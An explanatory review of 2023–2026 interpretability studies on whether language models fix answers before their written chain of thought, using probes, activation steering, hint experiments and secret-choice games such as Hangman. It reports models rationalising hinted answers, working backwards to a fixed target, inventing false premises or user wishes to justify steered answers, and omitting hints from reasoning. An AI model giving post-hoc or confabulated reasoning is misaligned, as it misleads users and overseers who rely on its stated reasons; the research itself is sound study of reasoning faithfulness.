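Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. All five were instruction-tuned but had no special training in long reasoning. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from a description of how objects were ordered, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt gave four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

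The team built a probe from the model's internal state at that last colon, before the model had written anything. For each task, they used 500 training questions to average the states before a "yes" and the states before a "no", and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely the model's state aligned with that direction. They shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

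They report the probe's success as AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model goes on to answer "yes" than to a random question it goes on to answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

On three of the tasks, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 for every model except the smallest, for which it was 0.81 on sport. On logical deduction it was between 0.69 and 0.88. These scores measure how well the probe predicted the model's own answer, right or wrong. The smaller Gemma model got only 77 per cent of the anachronism questions right, but its probe scored 0.997. If the errors were evenly split between "yes" and "no", a probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored about 0.77. So the probe must have picked up something about how this model was going to answer.

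Cox and colleagues suggest that probe scores are weaker on logical deduction because models work out those answers while they reason. Written reasoning helped most on that task, where it raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65 to 90 per cent. But that model also had the best probe score on the task, while the smaller Gemma model, whose accuracy stayed at 62 per cent with or without reasoning, had the worst. The answers of a model that is partly guessing may be hard to predict, whether it chooses them before or during its written reasoning.

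The team then tested whether the answers depended on the reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer. In the other, GPT-5 changed a few words of the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models.

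| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Removing the reasoning changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and both exceptions were on the sport task. On the anachronism task, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly and the models hardly needed their reasoning, yet misleading reasoning still changed more than half of each model's answers. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning that later reasons can overturn it. A system that pursued its answer would have reasoned its way back to it, as reasoning models often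 did in other studies when experimenters inserted one wrong step and let them continue.

The removal test is only indirect evidence that the answer came before the reasoning, although Cox and colleagues treat it as direct. The model could work out the answer afresh from the prompt, as in the experiments with edited reasoning. On logical deduction, the probe found the least sign of the answer before the reasoning, yet removing the reasoning changed few answers. An answer can therefore stay the same after removal even if it was not easy to read beforehand.

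### Steering towards the wrong answer

To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, the team added multiples of it to the model's state at every token after the prompt. They steered the model towards "no" on questions it had correctly answered "yes", and towards "yes" on the others. For comparison, they also steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction.

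The random vectors also changed answers, about half of them at high strength, as we would expect if the model had lost track of the question and was guessing between two options. Steering along the probe's direction always changed more answers, so general disruption can't be the whole explanation. The gap was widest in the largest Gemma and Qwen models, mainly because random vectors affected them less.

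The models often wrote reasons for their new, wrong answers. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check whether the stated premises were true and whether the conclusion followed from them. They call it confabulation when a model invents a premise that supports the answer. One model, steered towards "plausible" on a question about sport, wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. They call it non-entailment when the premises are true but the answer does not follow. One steered model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they were.

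The team classified a sample of 200 steered answers twice. In the first pass, they found 108 with both false premises and an invalid conclusion, 47 with invented premises and a valid conclusion, and 40 with true premises and an invalid conclusion. The two passes agreed on about four in five labels. Answers with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger, so some of what the steering produced was incoherence.

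Cox and colleagues use the other two patterns to argue against two simpler explanations. One is that steering changed only the reasoning, and the model then took its answer from the text. In that case, we would not expect correct reasoning to end in the wrong answer. The other is that steering only made the wrong answer more likely at the last step, but then we would not expect the model to invent premises that support it. These arguments address each explanation separately, but both effects could occur together. They applied the steering vector at every token, so it could make false premises more likely during the reasoning and the wrong answer more likely at the end, even if the model had not chosen an answer beforehand.

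The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim to have edited a commitment the model had already made. A cleaner experiment would add the vector only at the colon, before the reasoning begins, as some of the rhyme studies changed the state at a single token. If the answer still changed, that edit would have caused it.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. When Cox and colleagues converted it into the words it most favoured, many were meaningless fragments, but others fitted the task. The list for anachronisms included "impossible" in several models, and the list for social acceptability included "unacceptable" and "inappropriate". They conclude that the probe detects general concepts that settle the answer in context, and they think it reasonable to call such a concept the model's pre-committed answer. The difference between such a concept and an answer may not matter much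 for an easy yes-or-no question. But the impression that a sentence sounds impossible is a judgement about the sentence, and a reader can form it before deciding what to reply.

### Deciding whether to use a tool

Models trained specifically to reason might decide later. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested this on the decision to call a tool, an outside program such as a weather service. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests needed one of the available tools, while others had no suitable tool or left out information that the tool required.

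Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether it would call a tool with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.9 in the fourth. The prediction became less accurate soon after the reasoning began and recovered by the end. The probe's predictions at the start and end matched more than 80 per cent of the time.

Much of the probe's accuracy could come from the requests themselves. Some listed no tools, and the BFCL set mixed requests that had no suitable tool with simple requests that had one. A probe could therefore predict most decisions by detecting whether a suitable tool was available, even if the model had not yet decided. Scoring the probe only on requests where the model acts wrongly would show whether it detects the model's decision or the availability of a suitable tool, because in those cases the decision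 differs from what the request calls for.

The team also steered the models towards or away from calling a tool, using 100 new requests in each case. The table shows how often the decision changed at the highest strength. (The strength was greater for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL than in the other tests.)

| Requests and direction of steering | Qwen3-4B with reasoning | Qwen3-4B without reasoning | GLM-Z1-9B with reasoning |
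|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from a tool | 49% | 18% | 11% |
| When2Call, towards a tool | 62% | 29% | 21% |
| BFCL, away from a tool | 26% | 20% | 58% |
| BFCL, towards a tool | 53% | 27% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent, although the lowest rate at full strength is 11 per cent. As a control, the researchers steered at a similar strength with a direction for true and false statements from an unrelated logic task, and no decisions changed. This is a stronger control than a random vector because the direction carried real information about another yes-or-no question. The result makes general disruption an unlikely cause.

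When steering did change a decision, the model often wrote reasoning that justified the new one. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that it could use the volume control to play the song, then set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses. On When2Call, they agreed on 58 cases where steering had led Qwen3-4B to call a tool, and in 53 of them they judged that it had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call.

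Steering the models away from a tool call produced fewer inventions. Qwen3-4B's reasoning was more often long and hesitant, and GLM-Z1-9B often argued first for one action and then for the other. Steering also left some decisions unchanged. When Qwen3-4B kept its tool call on When2Call, steering increased the average length of its reasoning from 208 to 477 tokens. In one such case, the model went over how to enter the name of a Mexican state and then requested the same weather report as before. Keeping the call after longer reasoning looks like resistance to the steering, but here too the model could have reached the call afresh from the request.

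Esakkiraja and colleagues take their results as evidence that reasoning models can decide before they reason. The comparison within Qwen3-4B is partly evidence against this. If the reasoning only justified a decision the model had already made, leaving it out should not have made steering less effective. But steering changed more decisions when the model reasoned in all four tests, and by a wide margin in three of them. This difference could have other causes. The vector acted at every token, so longer reasoning gave it more text to influence, and it may also fit the model better in its reasoning mode.

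### Working backwards from a user's answer

Steering forces an answer on a model. A user can do something similar by suggesting an answer in ordinary language.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on easy and hard mathematics problems. When the model calculated the square root of 0.64, its internal features included one for the step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. In an invented example, if a user asks for five times a cosine and suggests 4, a model working backwards would divide 4 by 5 and report that the cosine is 0.8.

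The version of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* on the AI Alignment Forum compares the hinted calculation to rhyme planning, since in both cases the model settles the end first and then finds a way to reach it. One objection to the 2022 example is that the middle sentences of the answers about bugs did nothing to support the ending. That objection does not apply to the hinted calculation, where the model worked out the middle steps from the ending and those steps led to it. This is among the clearest cases of a language model working towards a fixed answer. But the user supplied that answer, so the case leaves open whether models set such targets for themselves. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that interpreting even a short prompt takes hours of human work.

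In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied hints on a much larger scale, with three open models and thousands of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a label hidden in the formatting of the question. They counted the reasoning as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option. The models switched most often when asked to explain an answer they had supposedly already given.

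Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict these switches about as well as another language model that had read all the reasoning. So the question and the hint were enough to make the outcome fairly predictable. This doesn't show that the answer was already fixed, because the probe may have detected that the question was hard for the model or that the hint was persuasive.

Another of their probes shows more directly that an option can be read from a model's state even if the model hasn't chosen it. At the end of the reasoning, this probe could identify the hinted option more than 86 per cent of the time in the Qwen and Gemma models, even when the model had rejected the hint and given a different answer.

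In the middle of the reasoning, the same kind of probe did little better than chance. If the models were choosing each step to suit the hinted option, we might expect the probe to detect that option throughout. The option could still have influenced the reasoning, because attention can retrieve information from the prompt at any step. But the result does not support the idea that the model keeps a representation of that option from step to step.

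Another post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests instead that a hint biases the reasoning as the model writes it. This fits Macar and colleagues' finding that sentences written with a hint in the prompt gradually pushed a model towards the wrong answer even when the hint was absent. The post also explains why models seldom mention hints. A model writes down an intermediate result, such as the decimal value of the hexadecimal number 66666, because it will need the result later. It has less reason to write down a hint, which is already in the prompt and doesn't result from any step. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that any description of a network's computation in words has to leave things out. A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning covers for an answer it had already chosen.

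### Reasoning models or easy questions

Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe was much less successful than in the instruction-tuned models on every task except anachronisms, where its AUC was above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering changed hardly any more answers than random vectors did. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the text, because reinforcement learning has made their written reasoning useful for earning rewards.

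The results on tool calls make it less likely that the two kinds of model differ in general. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran their probe on GPT-OSS 20B and found that it could already predict tool calls well when the reasoning had not yet begun. The early signal in this model was thus strong for tool calls and anachronisms but not for the other tasks. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not steer the model because it sends each token through only some of its component networks, and they thought it needed a different steering technique. Cox and colleagues steered it with the same technique they used on the other models, which may be why their steering had so little effect.

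Comparing tasks within one model gives clearer evidence. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall of facts, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At many points in the reasoning, the team tried to predict the final answer by using a probe, by interrupting the model and making it answer at once, and by having another language model judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

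On the recall questions, the probe and the interrupted model gave the eventual answer with high accuracy from the start, long before a reader could tell it from the text. On the science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.42 on recall and 0.01 on science. For GPT-OSS 120B it was 0.44 and 0.23. Larger models in the DeepSeek family also had readable answers earlier, presumably because they already knew more of the facts. Whether a model has an answer early thus seems to depend a great deal on whether it can answer without working anything out.

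Their study also shows that the simplest kind of probe can miss an answer that is present in a model's state, so a weak probe score is not strong evidence that the answer is absent. A simple probe on a single token, the kind that Cox and colleagues used, did hardly better than chance at predicting which of the four options the model would choose, but a probe that combined information from many tokens succeeded. The options were letters, which may be harder for a probe to detect than a concept such as "impossible".

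For harder problems, the answer tends to become stable partway through the reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and made them answer. The model's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In GPT-OSS 20B on one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Depending on the task, the jump came after 43 to 68 per cent of the reasoning in GPT-OSS 20B, but after only 13 to 23 per cent in Google's Gemma 4. The timing varied more between models than between tasks.

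These percentages don't measure how often a model has its answer before it begins, because the team left out every case where the model answered correctly without reasoning. This made sense because they wanted to study reasoning that made a difference, but it means their study and Boppana and colleagues' recall questions cover largely separate cases.

Before the jump, models often favoured one or more wrong answers with fairly high confidence and then dropped them. After it, they kept checking and expressing doubt, but the answer rarely changed. Scalena and colleagues say this later reasoning had little or no influence. To test that, they altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95 per cent of runs, compared with 61 per cent when they altered the numbers before it and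 removed the rest of the reasoning. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 72 and 27 per cent. The comparison is uneven, because the model still had the correct earlier reasoning to rely on when the later numbers were altered. Even so, altering half the later numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers, so a model can be ready to give an answer and still revise it when the text that follows contradicts it.

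### A leaning that does not last

A probe can score highly even when the model has not settled its answer. Suppose that, after reading a question, a model has a 90 per cent chance of ending on "yes" for half the questions and a 90 per cent chance of ending on "no" for the other half. The steps it samples while reasoning determine the outcome. Given one question that ended in "yes" and one that ended in "no", a probe that reads the model's leaning perfectly ranks them correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In another 18 per cent of pairs, both questions lean the same way and its ranking is right half the time, which adds 0.09. The AUC is therefore 0.90, although the model goes against its first leaning on one question in ten.

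Scores of 0.99, like those for anachronisms, leave much less room for the answer to change while the model reasons undisturbed. But the effect of the misleading reasoning showed that these scores do not predict what happens when someone else writes the reasoning.

What a probe detects may also differ from the answer the model would give at that moment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested this on arithmetic. Probes detected information about the digits to carry while the model was still reading the problem. But when the researchers stopped the reasoning at different points and asked for the answer, the model's answer usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end. The paper recommends checking whether the model already prefers the answer a probe finds, whether it keeps that preference as it continues reasoning, and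 whether changing its state changes the result.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives a small example of reasoning overturning a model's leaning. Qwen3-8B was asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 answers. Jo examined 22 of the answers with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. Just before the recommendation, the oracle reported "walk" for 10 of the 16 answers that recommended walking and for 5 of the 6 that recommended driving.

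On unrelated texts, the oracle chose "walk" in only 4 of 23 cases, so it was not simply biased towards that word. Jo suggests that walking was the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrode it. The oracle may also have detected only that the question was about a short journey, which would suggest walking regardless of the model's eventual answer. Its readings also depended on wording: when Jo showed it the state at the recommendation, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if the question was open. With so few answers, the rates are very uncertain, but in this sample the oracle's reading did not distinguish answers that ended in "walk" from those that ended in "drive".

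## Whether a model can hold a choice it has not written down

When a question has a right answer, it is hard to distinguish a model's judgement about the question from its choice of what to write. A guessing game avoids this problem, because a request to think of an object without naming it doesn't determine which object the model should choose.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot never picks an object. A person asks ChatGPT to think of something and tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. On their account, the model makes up each answer on the spot to fit the earlier ones. The person then gives up, asks what the object was, and has the model regenerate that reply several times. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name it every time, but Shanahan and colleagues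 expect the model to name different objects, each consistent with the whole dialogue.

An invented game shows why the regeneration matters. Suppose a model is inclined to name a cat with probability 0.4, a whale with 0.3, an eagle with 0.2 and a kettle with 0.1. If it makes up its answers as it goes, 90 per cent of the time it says that the object is alive. Asked next whether the object is bigger than a person, it says no two times in three. A cat and an eagle still fit, and it names the cat two times in three. The whole exchange has a probability of 0.9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.4. A player who drew an object at the start, with the same probabilities, would draw the cat and give the same answers equally often.

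A single game, however long, therefore can't distinguish the two players. But if the person regenerates the reveal five times, the player who chose says "cat" every time, while the one who makes up answers gives five identical replies only 14 per cent of the time.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* presents this as an argument and does not report how often the object changed. It focuses on the base model, although the example uses ChatGPT. Shanahan and colleagues also note that letting the model record an object in a hidden monologue or in code would easily fix the problem.

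### What the network could hold

A language model's architecture does not rule out its holding a choice it has not written down. Attention heads can read the internal states at all earlier tokens, as they do when a model retrieves a rhyme sound from the previous line. If a model writes "I've thought of an object", its internal state at those words could represent a whale, and attention heads could read that state before every answer.

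A model's internal states depend only on the text so far, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Chance enters when the sampler draws a token, which then appears in the text. A silent choice of an object would therefore have to follow from the conversation's wording by a fixed rule. The same opening would always lead to the same object, and regenerating the reveal would not change it. The regeneration test can thus detect a silent choice if the temperature is above 0.

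Ordinary training does little to teach a model to settle on a choice before writing it down. When a character in a story thinks of an object, the text before the reveal seldom shows which one the writer chose. If two in three such stories reveal a cat and the rest an eagle, next-token training favours a model that matches those proportions and penalises one that settles on the cat. Training on rewards removes that penalty, but a rater who reads one finished guessing game can't tell whether the model chose an object at the start.

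### Guessing a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues tested 17 models with a shorter game in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025). They told each model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it, and wrote the model's reply for it, saying that it had done so. They then asked whether the number was 1, 2, and so on up to 10, using a fresh conversation for each question and 200 trials per number. If a model has chosen a number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1.

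For 12 of the models the total was about 0.2 or less, and for seven of those it was exactly 0. Those seven answered that they had a number, then answered "no" to every possible one. In principle a model could hold a number and still habitually answer "no", but its answers would not show that it held one.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a much better total, 1.085, when it had ten numbers to choose from, but its closeness to 1 seems to be a coincidence. The total depended heavily on the range: it was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. With ten numbers, the model said "yes" to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. Every trial had the same opening, so a silent choice would have produced the same number each time.

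Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things. GPT-4o got through all the questions without contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of games, and GPT-4o mini never did. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a stored choice. But most of the contradictions must have had another cause, because GPT-4o still completed only 21 per cent of games when it was told the object at every step, and only 27.5 per cent when it was also given a correct ranking of all the objects.

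Consistent answers are also weak evidence of a choice. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a set of games for testing language models, includes a version of twenty questions in which the model loses as soon as it contradicts itself. A model that had chosen nothing would never lose if it made up each answer to fit its earlier ones.

### Asking for the secret after every turn

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, ran a test closer to the regeneration test. They gave a model ten numbers or ten objects, told it to pick one secretly, and had a second model ask it yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they asked the first model in a separate copy of the conversation which item it had selected. The main game continued without that exchange, so the model never saw which items it had named earlier.

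The table gives the share of turns at which the named item changed.

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Objects | Objects, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | – | 23% | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

In nearly every game the item changed at least once. The models without reasoning ran at temperature 0, so their changes came from the new questions and answers, not from random sampling. Reasoning did not reliably help, though some of the reasoning models had to run at a higher temperature, which may account for some of their changes.

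Luo and colleagues then tried to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to hold its choice more steadily. They penalised it whenever its probabilities for the ten items moved away from those it gave at the first reveal. The rate at which it changed its reveal fell from 37 to 14 per cent, but a judge model still found contradictions in the answers of every game, as it had before the training. The model had learned to repeat its reveal without making its answers fit the item it named. A stable reveal is therefore not enough to show that a model has chosen, because a player who has chosen an item uses it to answer the questions.

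### Hangman with and without notes

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether the secret a model reveals matches its answers to questions about that secret. A model hosted the word game Hangman, in which it had to choose a secret word and show where each correctly guessed letter belonged. After four turns the researchers split the conversation into six branches. In one they asked the model for the word. In each of the other five they asked whether a particular word was the secret, using the revealed word and four others that fitted the letters so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject the rest. In a second game the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

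All four models write reasoning before they reply, and chat services usually delete that reasoning between turns. The researchers compared this arrangement with one where the model kept all its earlier reasoning and one where a separate step updated a short set of private notes after each turn. They ran 50 games per condition at a temperature of 0.3.

| Game and what the model could see besides the conversation | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
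|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, nothing | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, private notes | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Illness, nothing | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Illness, earlier reasoning | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Illness, private notes | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

A hidden scratchpad makes a very large difference if it persists between turns. Four memory systems that stored and retrieved parts of the conversation helped little in Hangman, because the secret had never appeared in the conversation. Qwen3 32B did badly at the illness game partly because it often revealed the illness, which counted as a failure.

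A test of Google's Gemini 3 shows what goes wrong without such a record. Gemini chose "GALAXY" in its reasoning summary for the first turn, but that text was gone by the next turn. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave the word as "JUNGLE", and Gemini replied that there was no A.

The scratchpad results provide little evidence about whether a model can hold a choice it has not written down, because once the notes contain the word "planet", the model only has to read it. A number trick that Huang and colleagues tried provides little evidence either. They told models to think of four numbers and follow a series of instructions, after which the last remaining number should equal one set aside earlier. Models that answered directly succeeded in at most 26 per cent of trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 always succeeded. But the trick works for any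 four numbers, so a model could pick them in its reasoning after the final instruction and still pass.

### When a favourite looks like a choice

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that an agent that sees only the public conversation cannot guarantee consistent answers while more than one word could still be its secret. Suppose two words, s and s′, both fit the conversation so far, and the next question has a different correct answer for each. The agent sees the same text whichever word is the secret, so its probabilities for the reply are the same in both cases and can't be right for both.

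The argument assumes that either word could have been the secret, so it does not apply to an agent that always plays "planet". That agent needs no private memory, its answers are always consistent, and a player who doesn't know its habit learns nothing about the word until the letters reveal it. The argument also does not apply to any agent that derives its word from the opening text by a fixed rule. The proof therefore rules out secrets that vary while the text stays the same, but it does not rule out a silent choice of the kind a network could hold.

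The agent that always plays "planet" also passes the regeneration test, although it chose nothing during the game. This is a problem in practice because the models do favour certain answers. GPT-OSS 120B revealed "planet" more often than any other word, and GPT-OSS 20B leaned towards "python". In the number game, the preference for 7 resembles text-davinci-002's preference for 97. When Huang and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's temperature to 0.1, it answered "yes" to 7 in 89.5 per cent of trials and its total came to 0.985. A player who had chosen 7 would produce almost the same results, but only the sampling temperature had changed.

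A model may favour certain words, so an experimenter can first ask it, in separate conversations, to name a word for Hangman. Suppose it says "planet" 90 per cent of the time and "python" otherwise. If the model then plays a game without choosing a word, and the guessed letters rule out neither "planet" nor "python", two reveals from that game would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement at about that rate is therefore no evidence that the model had chosen a word.

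A stronger control would also vary some irrelevant detail of the opening, such as the player's name, because a silent choice can differ between games only if the text differs. The experimenter would regenerate the reveal many times for each opening.

| How the model gets its word | Reveals after one opening | Reveals after different openings |
|---|---|---|
| It draws a word at the reveal | Vary | Vary |
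| It has one favourite | Agree | Agree |
| It derives a word from the opening | Agree | Vary |

Even the last pattern would not show when the model chose its word, because the model could wait until the reveal to apply the same rule to the opening. Its answers in between would also have to fit the word. GPT-OSS 120B had a favourite word, but that did not help it with this part of the Hangman test. Without notes, it usually failed by confirming both the word it revealed and at least one other.

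### Disowning a word

If a model does hold an unwritten choice in its internal states, it might use that choice to check text attributed to it. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey was also the first author of the study of "rabbit" and "habit".

Lindsey asked models to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then wrote the reply for them, using a random word unrelated to the sentence, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say that word, the models usually called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the exchange but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the reply. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as intended, and in one case made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

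The experiment covered 50 pairs of sentences and words. Lindsey compared the matching vector with one for a random word to check that the effect depended on the concept and not just on the disturbance. Adding the matching vector after the forced reply did not have a similar effect. The model therefore based its verdict partly on its internal states from before the reply, not only on the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and it depended on adding the vector slightly more than halfway through the network's layers.

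Lindsey interprets this as a check against an earlier intention, meaning the model's own prediction of what it would say next. That is reasonable, since the vectors came from moments when the model was about to talk about the concept. But the vector may only have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that "bread" looked like a natural reply. The experiment shows that the model checks against an earlier state, but not that this state was an intention. Any such intention also concerned only the next word, which is far less than holding an object in mind through a game of twenty questions.

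Lindsey warns that such abilities are "highly unreliable", that the experiments used few prompts, and that inserted vectors do not occur in normal use. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.1 had to detect and name concepts inserted into its activations. It succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best setting, and it never falsely reported an insertion in 100 trials without one.

Another of Lindsey's experiments tests more directly whether a model can keep a word in mind silently. Lindsey asked the model to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Its activations matched the concept of aquariums more closely than when it was told not to think about them. In Opus 4.1 the match disappeared by the final layer, so the concept had essentially no effect on the words the model wrote. A model can therefore carry a concept through a passage that never mentions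 it. But the model had not chosen the word "aquariums", which was in the prompt, where attention could retrieve it at every token.
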